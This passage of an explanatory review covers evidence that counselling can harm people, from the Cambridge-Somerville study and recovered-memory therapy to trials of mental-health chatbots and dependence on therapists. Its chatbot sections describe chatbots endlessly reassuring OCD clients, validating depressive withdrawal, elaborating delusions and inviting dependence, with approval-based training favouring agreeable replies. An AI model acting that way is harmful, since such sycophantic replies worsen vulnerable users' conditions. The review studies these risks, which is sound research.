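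McCord found some support for the idea that the counsellors had given the boys expectations that their later lives did not meet. She later preferred a different explanation, that the harm came from the summer camps where counsellors had sent some of the boys. Troubled boys spent weeks there with little supervision and may have admired and encouraged each other's rule-breaking. Most of the harm appeared among the boys who went to camp, but the counsellors had not chosen them at random and may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble.

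The evidence of harm is weaker than its fame suggests. McCord looked at many outcomes, so some were more likely to differ by chance, and a letter in NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) points out that the individual differences were very small. The coin tosses also left the treatment group slightly worse off at the start. For example, 31% of the treated boys had a mother at home but no father, compared with 23% of the controls.

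Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men into their eighties and found no clear difference in deaths. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before 40. A comparison of matched pairs put the treated men's relative risk of dying before 40 at 1.15, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.55 to 2.43. The best-supported result is that years of kind attention brought no measurable benefit in any of the follow-ups.

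### Recovered-memory therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s some therapists came to believe that depression, eating disorders and many other problems in adults were caused by childhood sexual abuse that the client had repressed. If a client remembered no abuse, the therapist might use hypnosis, guided imagery or dream interpretation to bring the memory back. In a 1995 survey of American and British psychologists by Debra Poole and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents thought recovering memories was an important part of treatment, believed they could spot clients with hidden memories in the first session, and used at least two techniques to recover them.

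These techniques can also create false memories. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 people that a relative remembered them getting lost in a shopping mall as a small child. The story was false, but six of the 24 came to remember it at least in part. In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues combined eight later experiments of this kind and judged that about 30% of participants had formed a false memory. Critics reply that getting lost is common and mild, so the mall experiment can't show how easily people would come to remember abuse that never happened. The objection is fair, but a therapist has far more time than an experimenter, and a client who badly wants an explanation for her suffering.

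A client who forms a false memory of abuse may suffer as though the abuse had happened, and may cut off parents who did nothing wrong. In 1996, staff of a Washington State fund for crime victims reviewed 30 claims based on recovered memories. Three of the clients had had suicidal thoughts before they recovered the memories, and 20 had them afterwards. Twenty-five had been in work before, but only three still were after three years of therapy. The review had no comparison group, and people whose lives are getting worse may be more likely to apply for compensation, so these figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to therapy.

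Some recovered memories are accurate. In a 2007 study, Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for independent evidence of the abuse people remembered, such as another victim of the same abuser. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered the abuse, 37% of those who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recovered the memory in therapy. A lack of corroboration doesn't prove that a memory is false, and 16 is a small number. Still, the result suggests that the reliability of a recovered memory depends on whether someone used suggestive techniques to look for it.

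The practice also reached many people. In a 2019 survey of 2,326 American adults by Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast, 5% said that they had recovered memories of abuse in therapy of which they had previously known nothing. The therapists mostly worked separately, but they had read the same books and attended the same workshops, and so made the same mistake. (Attempts to change clients' sexual orientation, another practice built on a mistaken theory, belong with value imposition.)

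### Mental health lessons for whole schools

More recently, schools have begun to teach therapeutic skills to all pupils, whether or not they have problems. The reasoning is that mental illness often begins in adolescence, that these skills help patients, and that teaching everyone avoids singling anyone out.

The largest test of mindfulness lessons was the MYRIAD trial, which Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported in 2022. It involved 84 schools in the United Kingdom and 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 13. In about half the schools, teachers gave ten lessons on noticing thoughts and feelings without reacting to them. The others carried on with their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later the groups differed by at most about 0.02 standard deviations in behaviour, wellbeing and risk of depression, a negligible difference. A few secondary measures were slightly worse in the mindfulness group,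 and a further analysis suggested that the lessons might be unhelpful for pupils who already had symptoms. Most pupils had hardly practised at home, so the results apply more to compulsory mindfulness lessons than to mindfulness for people who want it.

WISE Teens, an Australian school programme, teaches pupils to handle distress and relationships in eight weekly classes. It is adapted from dialectical behaviour therapy, which was developed for people with severe difficulty controlling their emotions. Lauren Harvey and colleagues (2023) compared the programme with ordinary classes in a study of 1,071 young teenagers. Just after it ended, pupils who had taken it reported more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents than those who had not. Six months later, most of the differences had faded, but relationships with parents were still worse. Pupils who practised more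 at home did better, perhaps because they learned the skills properly or because more settled pupils were more likely to practise.

Neither programme would qualify for Lilienfeld's list on this evidence. MYRIAD mainly shows a lack of benefit, and most of the harm found in WISE Teens was short-lived and has not yet been replicated. Even so, a small average harm matters when a programme is meant for every child in a country.

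### Prevalence inflation

The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews offered an explanation for results like these in *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?* (2023). Their "prevalence inflation hypothesis" is that awareness campaigns and lessons raise the number of reported problems in two ways. Some people recognise a real disorder they had overlooked, which is what the campaigns are for. Others start to read ordinary distress as a disorder, which can make the distress worse.

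Suppose a boy gets nervous before speaking in class. A lesson teaches him that this can be a symptom of an anxiety disorder, and he decides that he has one. He watches himself for signs of anxiety and asks to be excused from presentations. Because he never finds out that he can cope with them, his fear grows, and within a year he may have a real problem. As more people report problems, schools and governments put more effort into raising awareness, which leads still more people to report them.

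Experimental evidence suggests that awareness of a disorder can lead to self-diagnosis. Dasha Sandra and colleagues (2025) assigned about 200 healthy young adults to a workshop on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or one on sleep. Those who learned about ADHD were more likely to wrongly conclude that they had it. Adding a short explanation of how people mistake normal experiences for symptoms reduced the effect, which suggests that awareness programmes could avoid some of the problem.

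The evidence that the label makes symptoms worse is weaker. Isaac Ahuvia and colleagues (2024) found that American students who described themselves as depressed felt less able to control their depression than students with similar symptoms who did not use the label. But the study surveyed the students only once, so feeling less control may have led them to adopt the label.

The strongest evidence against a general form of the hypothesis is a trial of Youth Aware of Mental Health, a programme of role-play and discussion about mental health. Danuta Wasserman and colleagues reported in 2015 on more than 11,000 pupils at 168 schools in ten European countries. After a year, 0.7% of pupils who had taken the programme reported a new suicide attempt, compared with 1.5% of the controls, so raising awareness evidently does not always make pupils worse. Hospitals in several countries have also treated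 more young people for self-harm, which is hard to attribute entirely to a looser use of words. Foulkes and Andrews presented their idea as a hypothesis to test. It seems to explain some disappointing programmes well, but it has not been shown to explain the overall rise in reported problems.

### Why the harm was hard to see

All these treatments had a sensible rationale, and usually the people who received them were pleased. About two-thirds of the treated men whom McCord traced said that Cabot's project had helped them, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. Stileman and Jones describe a review of early support after traumatic events at work in which symptoms did not change in 12 studies, yet participants in half of those studies still found the support helpful. (The pupils in MYRIAD were an exception, with mixed opinions of their lessons.)

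Improvement over time was equally misleading. In studies of debriefing without a control group, symptoms fell by an average of 1.78 standard deviations. If debriefing had caused that drop, it would be one of the most effective treatments in psychology. In the randomised trials, the difference between debriefed people and controls was close to zero. Most people recover from a shock without treatment, so even debriefing that slowed their recovery would have looked successful.

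Most of the programmes also went to people nobody had assessed as needing treatment. This limits the possible benefit more than the possible harm. Rose and colleagues cite a study in which 11% of road accident victims had PTSD a year later. At that rate, a hospital that debriefs 100 victims can prevent at most about 11 cases, but it can upset any of the 100. Cabot's staff did assess the boys, but they took in about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones to avoid stigma, so many may never have needed a counsellor.

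Recovered-memory therapy fits this pattern only in part. Its clients had come for help with real problems, and the case against it was built from laboratory experiments, former clients who withdrew their accusations, and court cases, without any controlled trial. The harm was severe and unusual enough for people to notice it. Nobody would have noticed slightly more depression among teenagers or a slower recovery after a car crash, because both are common anyway. Finding harm of that kind takes a group of similar people who did not get the treatment, and once a programme has gone out to everyone, no such group is left. (An online service can keep one by introducing changes to some users before others.)

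## Whether and how AI counselling makes people worse

There is little direct evidence on whether general-purpose chatbots make clients worse, because the chatbots became available to almost everyone at once, before anyone had compared people who confide in them with similar people who do not. The evidence consists mainly of a few short trials, most of them of purpose-built chatbots, and tests with simulated clients. Online therapy programmes are a useful precedent, since people have been working through them without a therapist since the early 2000s.

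### Internet therapy without a therapist

A self-guided internet programme is a fixed course of lessons and exercises, usually in CBT. Nobody discusses the content with the client, so critics worried that nobody would notice if she got worse. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, collected the individual records of 3,805 adults with depressive symptoms from 13 randomised trials and applied the reliable change criterion to each person. Of the people given a programme, 5.8% deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the controls. The programmes therefore prevented one case of deterioration for every 30 people, compared with one for every 20 in the trials of psychotherapy for depression described earlier. The researchers found no type of client who did worse with a programme than without one.

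More people dropped out of the programmes (28%) than out of the control groups (22%). The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that dropouts had fared like similar people who stayed. If about half of the extra dropouts had deteriorated, the programmes' advantage would disappear. That seems unlikely, but the real advantage could well be smaller than it looks.

Later studies are compatible with this result but add little certainty. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* pooled trials of internet treatment for depression around childbirth. Treated participants had 0.80 times the odds of reliable deterioration that controls had (interval 0.49 to 1.32). In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious students, deterioration after three months was about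 ten percentage points less common with self-help than on a waiting list, but chance could explain the difference. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* reports a deterioration rate of 3.8% for a German online service in ordinary use. That service refers clients who deteriorate to more intensive care, and some clients had a human guide.

These rates are reassuring about self-guided programmes, but they don't necessarily apply to chatbots. Psychologists write every sentence of a programme in advance, and it is much the same for everybody. It can't respond to a client who says that her life is hopeless, so it can't agree with her, as a chatbot could.

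### What the chatbot trials found

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues between therapists and clients. *Randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH, reports that people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder improved more with Therabot than on a waiting list. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a client expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. About half of the 210 participants used the chatbot, so staff stepped in over safety roughly once for every seven users. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, which is quite different from what most users of AI counselling have.

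*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, an app made by the company that ran the trial, with a digital workbook containing the same CBT exercises, which is a harder comparison to beat than a waiting list. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. On average, the extra time, about 45 minutes per person over six weeks, did not visibly help or harm clients.

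*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built chatbot, ChatMind, with ChatGPT and with no treatment. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client works out small steps towards what she wants. After three weeks, both chatbot groups scored lower than the untreated group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The differences on a second depression questionnaire, and for anxiety and wellbeing, were smaller and could have been due to chance. The two chatbots did about equally well, which fits John Torous's view that tuning a model for mental health currently adds little. But with around 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the chatbots.

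Two further trials bear on safety. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, one using a language model and the other using only prewritten replies. The researchers did not set out to measure symptoms. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the longest trial, which gave pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities in the United States either a chatbot about maternal health or a monthly children's book. After a year the groups differed by 0.1 points in anxiety and 0.2 points in depression, and the intervals suggest that an average effect of more than a point in either direction is unlikely. The chatbot was not built as a counsellor, so this result is only indirect evidence about AI counselling.

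| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, from C4TBH | 210 | Waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 more of optional use | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections by staff |
| Woebot, from Campellone and colleagues | 160 | Version with prewritten replies | 2 weeks | No serious adverse events |
| Limbic Care, from McFadyen and colleagues | 540 | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | No difference in adverse events |
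| ChatMind and ChatGPT, from Kuta and colleagues | 147 | Each other, and no treatment | 3 weeks | No adverse events reported |
| Maternal health chatbot, from Yesil | 400 | Children's books | 12 months | More pregnancy complications in one analysis, but not in a fuller one |

None of the five has a deterioration rate among its main results, so they leave open whether a minority of clients got worse.

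The average benefits are modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports a synthesis of 20 trials in which chatbots based on language models reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations. A stricter calculation could not rule out the possibility of no effect. Only two of the trials had a low risk of bias, few followed clients beyond three months, and most said little about safety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression, 0.40, and almost none on anxiety. Psychotherapy's effect on depression is 0.73, though the comparison groups differ.

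The number of adverse events a trial reports depends heavily on how the researchers looked for them. Kuta and colleagues reported none among 147 people over three weeks. McFadyen and colleagues asked about new physical or mental health problems every week, and more than a third of each group reported at least one. Kuta's participants most likely had problems too, but nobody asked in the same way. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* examined 37 studies of self-guided digital help for young people, and only 12 described how the researchers had assessed adverse events.

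Small trials can't rule out much harm, even with careful monitoring. When none of n people has a given event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% interval). None of the 81 people who used the language-model version of Woebot had a serious adverse event, so the true two-week rate could be as high as about 3.7%. Deterioration is more common, but a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 5% to 10%, and none of the five trials was that large.

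The studies also largely left out the people most likely to be harmed. The Limbic trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, the Woebot trial excluded those with a recent suicide attempt or a current suicide plan, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. These are sensible precautions in an experiment, but general-purpose chatbots don't screen their users this way.

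Campellone and colleagues read all 2,207 replies the language model generated. None gave a diagnosis or medical advice, or broke any other rule set in advance. But when one person wrote only that they were hungover, the chatbot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply is friendly, but it would be a bad one for someone with a drinking problem.

### How a comforting reply can keep a problem going

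Obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) is the clearest example. Suppose a woman with OCD touches a door handle and fears that she will infect her baby. She asks a chatbot whether this could happen, and it correctly tells her that the risk is tiny. Her anxiety drops within seconds. That relief reinforces the habit of asking, so she asks sooner the next time she is afraid. She also never learns that the anxiety would have faded on its own, or that she can cope without being certain. Soon she wonders whether she mentioned that the handle was wet, doubts the answer, and asks again.

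Even if every reply in this conversation is accurate and kind, the disorder gets stronger. The standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, weakens it by having the woman touch the handle and then wait for the fear to subside without asking for reassurance, washing or checking.

Clinicians call it accommodation when relatives answer such questions, check the locks on the client's behalf or help her avoid whatever she fears. Relatives do it out of kindness, but it tends to go along with worse symptoms, and there is experimental evidence that reducing it helps. In a 2020 trial with 124 anxious children, Eli Lebowitz and colleagues treated one group by working only with the parents, teaching them to be supportive while accommodating less. Those children improved about as much as the others, who had CBT themselves.

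Accommodation by a relative has limits, because the relative gets tired of the question or goes to sleep. A chatbot will answer the same question forty times, even at three in the morning. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions that use of Therabot rose at times when people tend to feel unwell, such as the middle of the night.

A chatbot can make depression worse by agreeing with a user's reasons for withdrawing. Suppose a man writes that nothing will ever improve and that he is going to cancel dinner with friends. The chatbot replies that it makes sense to withdraw after all he has been through. He feels understood and stays at home, missing something that might have lifted his mood. The next day, he sees another lonely evening as evidence that his life is empty. A CBT therapist would also acknowledge how bad he feels, but would treat his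 prediction as something to test, perhaps by suggesting that he go to the dinner for half an hour and then compare it with what he had expected.

Clinicians may call it collusion when a therapist goes along with a client in this way. The two of them avoid a painful subject, or settle into a shared view of the problem, because doing otherwise would be uncomfortable for both. The therapist may fear the client's anger or enjoy being liked. A chatbot can produce the same result without any such motive, because training on human approval favours agreeable replies. One purpose of supervision, which chatbots usually lack, is to give a colleague the chance to spot collusion.

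With psychosis, the danger is that the chatbot will elaborate on a delusion. For example, a man might tell it that the noises he hears are his neighbours spying on him. The chatbot accepts this and suggests what the neighbours might want, instead of asking what else could explain the noises. To him this looks like confirmation from an independent source, although the chatbot has only built on what he wrote. When he comes back with more details, the model bases its next answer partly on his earlier messages and its own replies, so the conversation can drift further from reality with each exchange. A clinician would normally ask how frightened he is and whether he is sleeping, without endorsing the belief or arguing about it.

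Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, describe all three patterns, along with similar ones in people with mania or an intense fear of abandonment. In their account, the behaviour that harms these people often helps other clients. Reassurance is fine for someone with a single ordinary worry, and good therapists routinely validate feelings. A general instruction to be warm and supportive therefore can't prevent these loops, and may encourage them.

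### Tests with simulated clients

Weilnhammer and colleagues built a system called SIM-VAIL to look for such loops. One language model plays a client, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the conversation. Each client has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) and one of six aims:

- getting a belief confirmed
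- getting permission for something risky
- getting reassurance or help with avoiding a fear
- becoming close to the chatbot
- playing down symptoms
- romanticising symptoms

The researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. The simulated clients were not allowed to ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that bad replies could not simply be answers to forbidden requests. Conversations typically lasted eight exchanges, and at most ten. The scoring model gave scores from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions chosen by three psychiatrists, including agreeing with unhealthy beliefs, encouraging risky actions, feeding reassurance cycles, inviting dependence, and expressing stigma. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the results below are from the February preprint.

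Worrying behaviour occurred in most of the chatbots and with nearly every type of client. It was most marked with clients who had psychosis or mania, and least marked with those who had OCD. Of the clients' aims, romanticising symptoms and seeking closeness drew the worst replies, and seeking reassurance drew the least worrying. Some combinations of condition and aim were especially risky, such as romanticising symptoms in depression and playing them down in mania.

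The low scores for OCD and reassurance are surprising because the loop fits that disorder well. The chatbots may have handled these clients well, but the ranking uses a general score for concerning behaviour, and a correct answer about germs does not look concerning. When the researchers examined which kinds of risk occurred, OCD conversations leaned towards reassurance, avoidance and dependence. The limit of ten exchanges also makes it hard to detect harm from asking the same question for weeks.

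Risk tended to build up over a conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Many safety tests score only a single reply, so they would miss the gradual rise. Part of the build-up may come from the study's design, because the simulated clients kept pushing towards their aim and could rewind a conversation to try a different message. But a real person with a fixed belief may be just as persistent.

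Newer chatbots were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Sonnet 4.5 also played the clients, which might have affected its score. Favouritism in the scoring is less of a concern, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave closely matching scores (a correlation of 0.9). The newest chatbots in the study date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how current models compare. The improvement between generations suggests that developers can reduce these risks.

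Weilnhammer and colleagues also report trade-offs, in which reducing one risk could make another worse. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which many scores vary together. The first component ran from good therapeutic behaviour to bad and accounted for 62% of the variation, so the risks mostly rose and fell together. The second accounted for only 8.5% and separated conversations with problems of dependence, avoidance and reassurance from those with stigma or support for harming others. A trade-off could arise if, for instance, a developer made a chatbot warmer to avoid stigma and it then invited more dependence. But the trade-offs are a plausible inference from fairly weak patterns, because nobody in this study altered a chatbot to reduce one risk and then measured the others.

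These results may not apply to real people, because the simulated clients had no depression that could get worse and their profiles were written to provoke problems. Real people may also ignore a bad reply, change the subject or ring a friend. One of the study's own psychiatrists checked the automatic scores and found them accurate, but that shows only that the replies looked bad to a clinician.

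The simulation could also understate the risk. Each conversation started afresh, but many real users have months of history with a chatbot, and replies tend to get worse in long conversations. We therefore can't use the 810 conversations to estimate how often real clients meet such replies, or to learn what happens to those clients afterwards. The conversations are better evidence for comparing chatbots, because each one was tested with the same 30 profiles.

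### Delusions and chatbots

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news reports, found at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. Other reports described people who became delusional or paranoid after long use, some of whom needed hospital treatment. Most of these interpretations came from journalists and families, and the review warns against treating them as clinical findings.

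Cases like these would come to light even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. In 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, around 240,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop one each year regardless of their chatbot use, and many would have talked to ChatGPT about their new beliefs. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 24,000 extra cases a year, and no one could tell from news reports which cases they were.

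*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found only seven articles devoted to the subject, six of them theoretical. These suggest several ways a chatbot could contribute to psychosis besides agreeing with the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night loses sleep, which is a risk factor for psychosis, and may see less of the people who would have questioned the belief. The chatbot can also become part of the delusion, as when a person thinks it is sending them special messages.

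The seventh article, by Yeung and colleagues, tested chatbots with simulated users whose messages became more and more delusional. Its evidence covers only the chatbots' replies. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user hinted at it than when the user stated it openly. Early psychosis often appears as hints, so a safeguard that reacts only to blatant delusions may act too late.

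### Why nobody can give a rate of harm

Diel and colleagues searched for research on every kind of mental harm from these chatbots and included 119 articles.

| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Theory and opinion |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests of replies to invented cases (18 articles) |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Surveys, interviews and a few experiments |
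| Dependence | 36 | Mostly surveys at a single point in time (19 articles) |
| Delusions | 7 | Almost entirely theory |

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people used a chatbot, how many of them got worse, and how many similar people got worse without it. Tests with invented cases count bad replies but involve no users. Interviews and online forums describe people who feel harmed, but not how many others used the same chatbot without trouble. Surveys can count both the users and those who got worse, but they rarely have a suitable comparison group. Only two of the 29 articles on mental health support studied real patients talking to a chatbot.

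OpenAI's own figures have the same limitation. Diel and colleagues cite the company's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Some of these people may have got worse because of the chatbot and others may have been helped by it, but the estimate doesn't separate them.

The review deliberately left out research on benefits, so it does not show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The review also points out that randomised trials designed to test for harm are often unethical. But a trial that tests whether a chatbot helps can also count the people who deteriorate, which is how Karyotaki and colleagues got their rates for internet therapy. The chatbot trials could do the same with the questionnaires they already use.

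Heavy users of chatbots tend to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, but this finding is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Distressed people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and there is good evidence that this happens. In a study described by Diel and colleagues, Huang and colleagues questioned 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In another study, Danish students said that low mood and loneliness prompted them to seek a chatbot's support.

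Heavier chatbot use can correlate with anxiety even when the chatbot isn't making people more anxious. In the trial with pregnant women and new parents, heavier users were more anxious, but the chatbot group as a whole was no more anxious than the group that got children's books. The simplest explanation is that anxious people had more questions.

But selection does not rule out harm. The chatbot might have made some heavy users more anxious while calming other people, and the averages would still have matched. A man who turns to a chatbot because he is depressed can also become more depressed because of what it tells him. If people in distress are the most likely to use chatbots, more people are exposed to the loops described above. To test whether these loops cause harm, researchers would have to randomly assign similar clients to a more agreeable or a more challenging version of the same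 chatbot and measure their symptoms over several months.

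## Dependence on a therapist and on a chatbot

Some clients feel better by the end of counselling but are less able to manage alone. For example, a woman's depression score may fall while she loses the ability to get through a bad evening or answer a difficult letter without first talking to her counsellor. Reliance on a counsellor becomes dependence, and a harm, only when it persists at the expense of the client's own coping, relationships or obligations.

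### What counts as dependence

Attachment, frequent use and long treatment can each occur without dependence. A client can be very fond of her counsellor and still cope well between conversations. A man learning to handle panic attacks might consult a chatbot ten times a day for a month and then hardly at all. Some illnesses may require long treatment. If someone with recurrent depression sees a therapist for five years and keeps his job and his friends because of it, the therapy is supporting the rest of his life.

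Behavioural addiction is a loss of control over an activity such as gambling. The person craves it, feels restless without it and fails to cut down. Addiction and dependence often overlap, but either can occur without the other. A client who checks every decision with her counsellor may depend on the counsellor without craving the sessions, while someone might be unable to stop role-playing with a fictional character all night but not rely on it for support.

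Suppose two recently divorced women each talk to a chatbot for forty minutes every evening. The first uses it to rehearse an awkward phone call to her brother. She makes the call, and the next evening she works out what to say to him at Christmas. After two months she has joined a choir and skips the chatbot on the nights she is out. The second woman also feels better after each conversation. She used to ring a friend in the evenings, but the chatbot is easier, and the friend has stopped ringing too. She asks the chatbot how to reply to her manager's emails. When the service goes down for a weekend, she leaves a letter from her landlord unopened until the chatbot is back.

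In the first few weeks, the two women's usage records would look identical, and their mood scores might too. Only the second woman is dependent, because her reliance has led her to lose a friendship and some of her ability to cope. Telling them apart requires looking at the rest of their lives at two different times.

The definition is harder to apply to people who have little company to lose. A housebound man with no friends may talk to a chatbot all day without giving up time with anyone. He is dependent only if he would otherwise have had something better, for instance if he turns away a volunteer visitor because talking to the chatbot takes less effort. Often nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

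### Dependence on human therapists

Sigmund Freud discussed the problem in his 1937 essay *Analysis Terminable and Interminable*. He recalled a wealthy young Russian, later known as the Wolf Man, who had grown comfortable in treatment and stopped making progress. Freud announced that the coming year of treatment would be the last. The deadline got the analysis moving again, and in 1914 Freud believed the cure was permanent. But the man returned to treatment after the First World War and saw analysts on and off for much of his life. Freud concluded that a deadline can work if the analyst chooses the right moment, but can't guarantee that the work is complete.

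Later clinicians mostly put dependence down to the client's personality. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, examined the possibility that treatment itself brings it about. They wrote 41 statements for clients to rate from 1 to 7, and after testing them kept 18, in three groups:

- submissive dependency, such as "I present all my decisions to my therapist"
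- need for contact, such as "I have a need for contact with my therapist"
- lack of perceived alternatives, such as "Only my therapist can help me with my problems"

Among 742 Dutch outpatients, the third group correlated most strongly with clients' own judgement that they were dependent on their treatment (0.60). Studies of couples find that people in a relationship tend to think less of other possible partners, and the researchers suggest that a client with a good therapist may similarly come to think less of what her friends can offer. Dependence correlated only weakly with symptoms of a dependent personality (0.28), so personality is probably not the whole explanation.

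Geurtzen and colleagues had also included statements about trust and closeness, such as "My therapist really understands me". These formed a separate group and correlated only weakly (0.24) with clients' judgement that they were dependent, so the researchers left them out of the final questionnaire. This is evidence that attachment and dependence are different.

The questionnaire doesn't quite measure dependence as a harm, because it covers how much clients feel they need their therapist but hardly covers how that need harms them. The average score was close to the midpoint, and half the clients in the sample had already had more than 50 sessions. Many people who need their therapist that much may simply be ill and receiving good care.

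In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, Rozental and colleagues (2016) present the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which lists 32 unwanted effects grouped under symptoms, quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. Clients report whether each one happened, how much it bothered them and whether the treatment caused it. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021) gave a shorter version to 244 Germans who had been in therapy within the past six years. Few reported dependency on the therapist, but those who did usually blamed the treatment for it. Both questionnaires rely on clients to notice their own dependence, and some of the most dependent clients may not notice it.

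Estimates of how common dependence is vary widely. Geurtzen, Karremans and colleagues (2023), in *"I Need You!" Patients' Care Dependency Patterns During Psychotherapy for Personality Disorders*, cite surveys in which between 5 and 18% of current or former clients felt highly dependent on their treatment or even addicted to their therapist. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, a study of people in hospital with chronic depression, reports 45%, but that figure includes anyone who reported even slight dependence. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score was 0.21 and nobody scored above 1.5. People living on a ward also have good reason to depend on its staff.

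It is even less clear how long dependence lasts. In one survey that Geurtzen and colleagues cite, 29% of 134 people who had been in therapy for depression felt worse after it ended because they missed the conversations. The survey doesn't separate ordinary sadness that lasts a few weeks from being unable to cope a year later, which would be a serious harm. Strauss and colleagues included people who had finished treatment, but they interviewed each person only once, so their survey can't show how long any dependence lasted.

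### Useful dependence and planned endings

Many therapists think some dependence early in treatment is helpful. A new client has often tried everything she can think of and given up. If she relies on her therapist for a while, she may attempt things she would never have dared to do alone. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby compared this to a small child who explores further from a parent when he knows he can run back. He called the parent a secure base and thought a therapist should provide one too.

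The evidence fits this view only partly. In the Dutch survey, clients who were more dependent reported a better working relationship with their therapist (correlations of about 0.3), and a good relationship tends to predict a good result. But they also had somewhat more symptoms and less confidence in themselves. Dependence may have made them worse, or people who are more ill may need more help.

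Studies that follow clients over time give a better idea of how dependence relates to outcomes. Geurtzen and colleagues (2023) followed 113 people with personality disorders through nine months of intensive group therapy. The clients' need for contact with their therapists grew, but this made no clear difference to how well they did. Other aspects of their dependence decreased, and clients with larger decreases also had larger reductions in symptoms. In *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, Glanert and colleagues (2021) studied people in a day programme for depression and found that more dependent people tended to have more symptoms at the end.

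In *Care dependency may help and hurt psychological treatment* (2019), Geurtzen and colleagues studied 136 trainee therapists whose fellow students treated them as part of the course. Dependence did not predict less improvement. However, trainees who saw few alternatives to the treatment wanted more strongly to continue it, even after the researchers controlled for remaining symptoms. This suggests that dependence can prolong a treatment after it has worked, although the researchers measured only the wish to continue.

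Together, these results make high dependence in the third week much less worrying than dependence that is still high in the thirtieth. They don't establish that falling dependence causes recovery, because people need their therapist less as they recover. No one has worked out how much dependence is best at the start.

Therapists try to reduce dependence over time by planning the end of therapy. In CBT, therapist and client often agree at the start on roughly how many sessions they will have, and the therapist occasionally mentions how many are left. The therapist suggests each exercise at first, and the client gradually takes over until she is designing her own. The last sessions may be two or four weeks apart, so she can handle a bad fortnight and then discuss how she did it. Before they finish, they write down what has helped and what she will do if the problem returns, and they may arrange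 a check-up some months later.

Interpersonal therapists use the last few sessions to talk about the end of treatment, and psychodynamic therapists treat a client's anger or sadness about it as something to understand. Practice often falls short of this. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (2014), by Bystedt and colleagues, some therapists complained that their colleagues fail to see treatment as a way of making clients more self-reliant. They considered long treatments especially risky, and one described clients who become less independent as they improve.

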